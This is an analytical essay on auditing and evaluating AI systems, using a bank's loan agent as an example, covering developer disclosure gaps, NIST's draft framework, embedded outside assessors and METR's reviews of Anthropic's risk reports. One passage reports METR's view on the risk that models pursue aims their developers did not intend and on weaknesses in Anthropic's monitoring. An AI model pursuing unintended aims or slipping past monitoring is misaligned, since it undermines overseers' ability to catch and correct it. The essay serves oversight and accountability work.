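In the alliance's trial, manual checks caught invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. The trial also showed that the test would break if a provider retired the model that scored the answers. The bank might face this if its auditor used one language model to grade letters written by another.

International advice has similar limits. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out practices for outside evaluators. The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score. It recommends comparing a sample of automated scores with human judgements. For the loan agent, this means people should read some of the letters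 even if software grades them all.

The document leaves tests of agents to other publications, although many of its practices also apply to agents. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as bias tests. It excludes advice on interpreting results too, so an auditor could follow it closely and still have to decide alone whether a five-point gap is acceptable.

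NIST's second draft of the year, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), does cover agents. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments from a set of test events and tools. Comments closed on 6 October. The bank could use the method to test whole applications, from the first document to the final letter. But because each organisation builds its own assessment, two banks' results may not be comparable.

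### What do agent developers disclose?

A bank that doesn't want to test everything itself could look for the developer's results, but it would usually find very little. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had an agent-specific system card, which is a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks.

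Certificates were much more common. The researchers found compliance standards for all but five of the 30 agents, and for many of them these included information security standards or ISO/IEC 42001. HubSpot's agent builder had several compliance credentials and had undergone an external security test, but the company published neither the test's method nor its results. A bank's purchasing department could fill in most of its questionnaire from such documents without learning how often the agent makes mistakes.

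The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes one of the researchers, who complained that many developers focus on the underlying language model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agents built on it. A test of the model alone would not reveal that the loan agent can order a second credit report.

The researchers did not test the agents for the index, and a company that publishes nothing may still have tested its product thoroughly. Only 23 per cent of the companies responded when asked for corrections. The figures are almost a year old. The index also leaves out agents for a single field, so it would not have included one that only handles loans. The bank can ask a supplier for unpublished results under a confidentiality agreement, and a refusal would be informative.

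### Outside assessors at the leading developers

A few developers now let outside assessors see much more than the developers publish. Most of their work concerns catastrophic risks rather than decisions about individuals, but it is the most developed form of outside assessment for language models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a section on the risk that models could automate AI research. It then updated the review, anticipating changes to Anthropic's public report. An outside reviewer can therefore get a company to revise its argument, which a certificate can't do.

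METR's October review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covered the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

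A certificate would have had to reduce all this to a pass or a fail. METR separated its conclusion from the evidence for it, and so told readers that the reassurance would weaken as models improved. It also reported that examples missing from the public version had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, so people who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view.

Assessors' access and right to publish therefore matter. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

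OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's staff have less authority than the bank examiners they are compared to, because they are there by Anthropic's agreement. Examiners get their authority from the law, and a bank can't easily switch supervisors because it dislikes their findings. A developer has some reason to honour an agreement like METR's, since ending it after a critical report would look bad, but that is weaker protection than a legal power. Redactions are reasonable when they protect security or trade secrets. Assessors could make them less worrying by stating whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusion, as METR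 in effect did.

### What will the new auditors audit against?

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

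The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. A serious audit takes much longer than a month, so the gap may do little harm if the contracts allow for it. But if a company agrees the scope in December, its audit could leave out something the January standards require.

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write. An AI auditor could check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. This is useful, but a developer that promises little will pass easily. The auditor could also use ISO/IEC 42001, but an audit against that standard would assess the developer's management processes and reveal almost nothing about the model's behaviour.

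An auditor could judge the quality of a developer's tests against the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code requires model evaluations to be valid within the test, valid outside it and reproducible. The auditor could repeat an evaluation to see whether she gets the same result. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

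Minimum standards for internal controls would probably help most with process, such as who can stop a release and who reads the logs. If they covered only process, an auditor could confirm that a company had a safety team without finding out whether the team's tests would detect a dangerous model. The standards could also require auditors to run some tests themselves and report how sure they are of the results.

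None of this would cover the software firm that builds the loan agent or the bank that uses it, but the bank could still follow METR's method. It would write down why it believes the agent treats applicants fairly and reads their documents correctly, give an outside reviewer the evidence, including any that is unfavorable, and let the reviewer publish which of the bank's claims she would accept.
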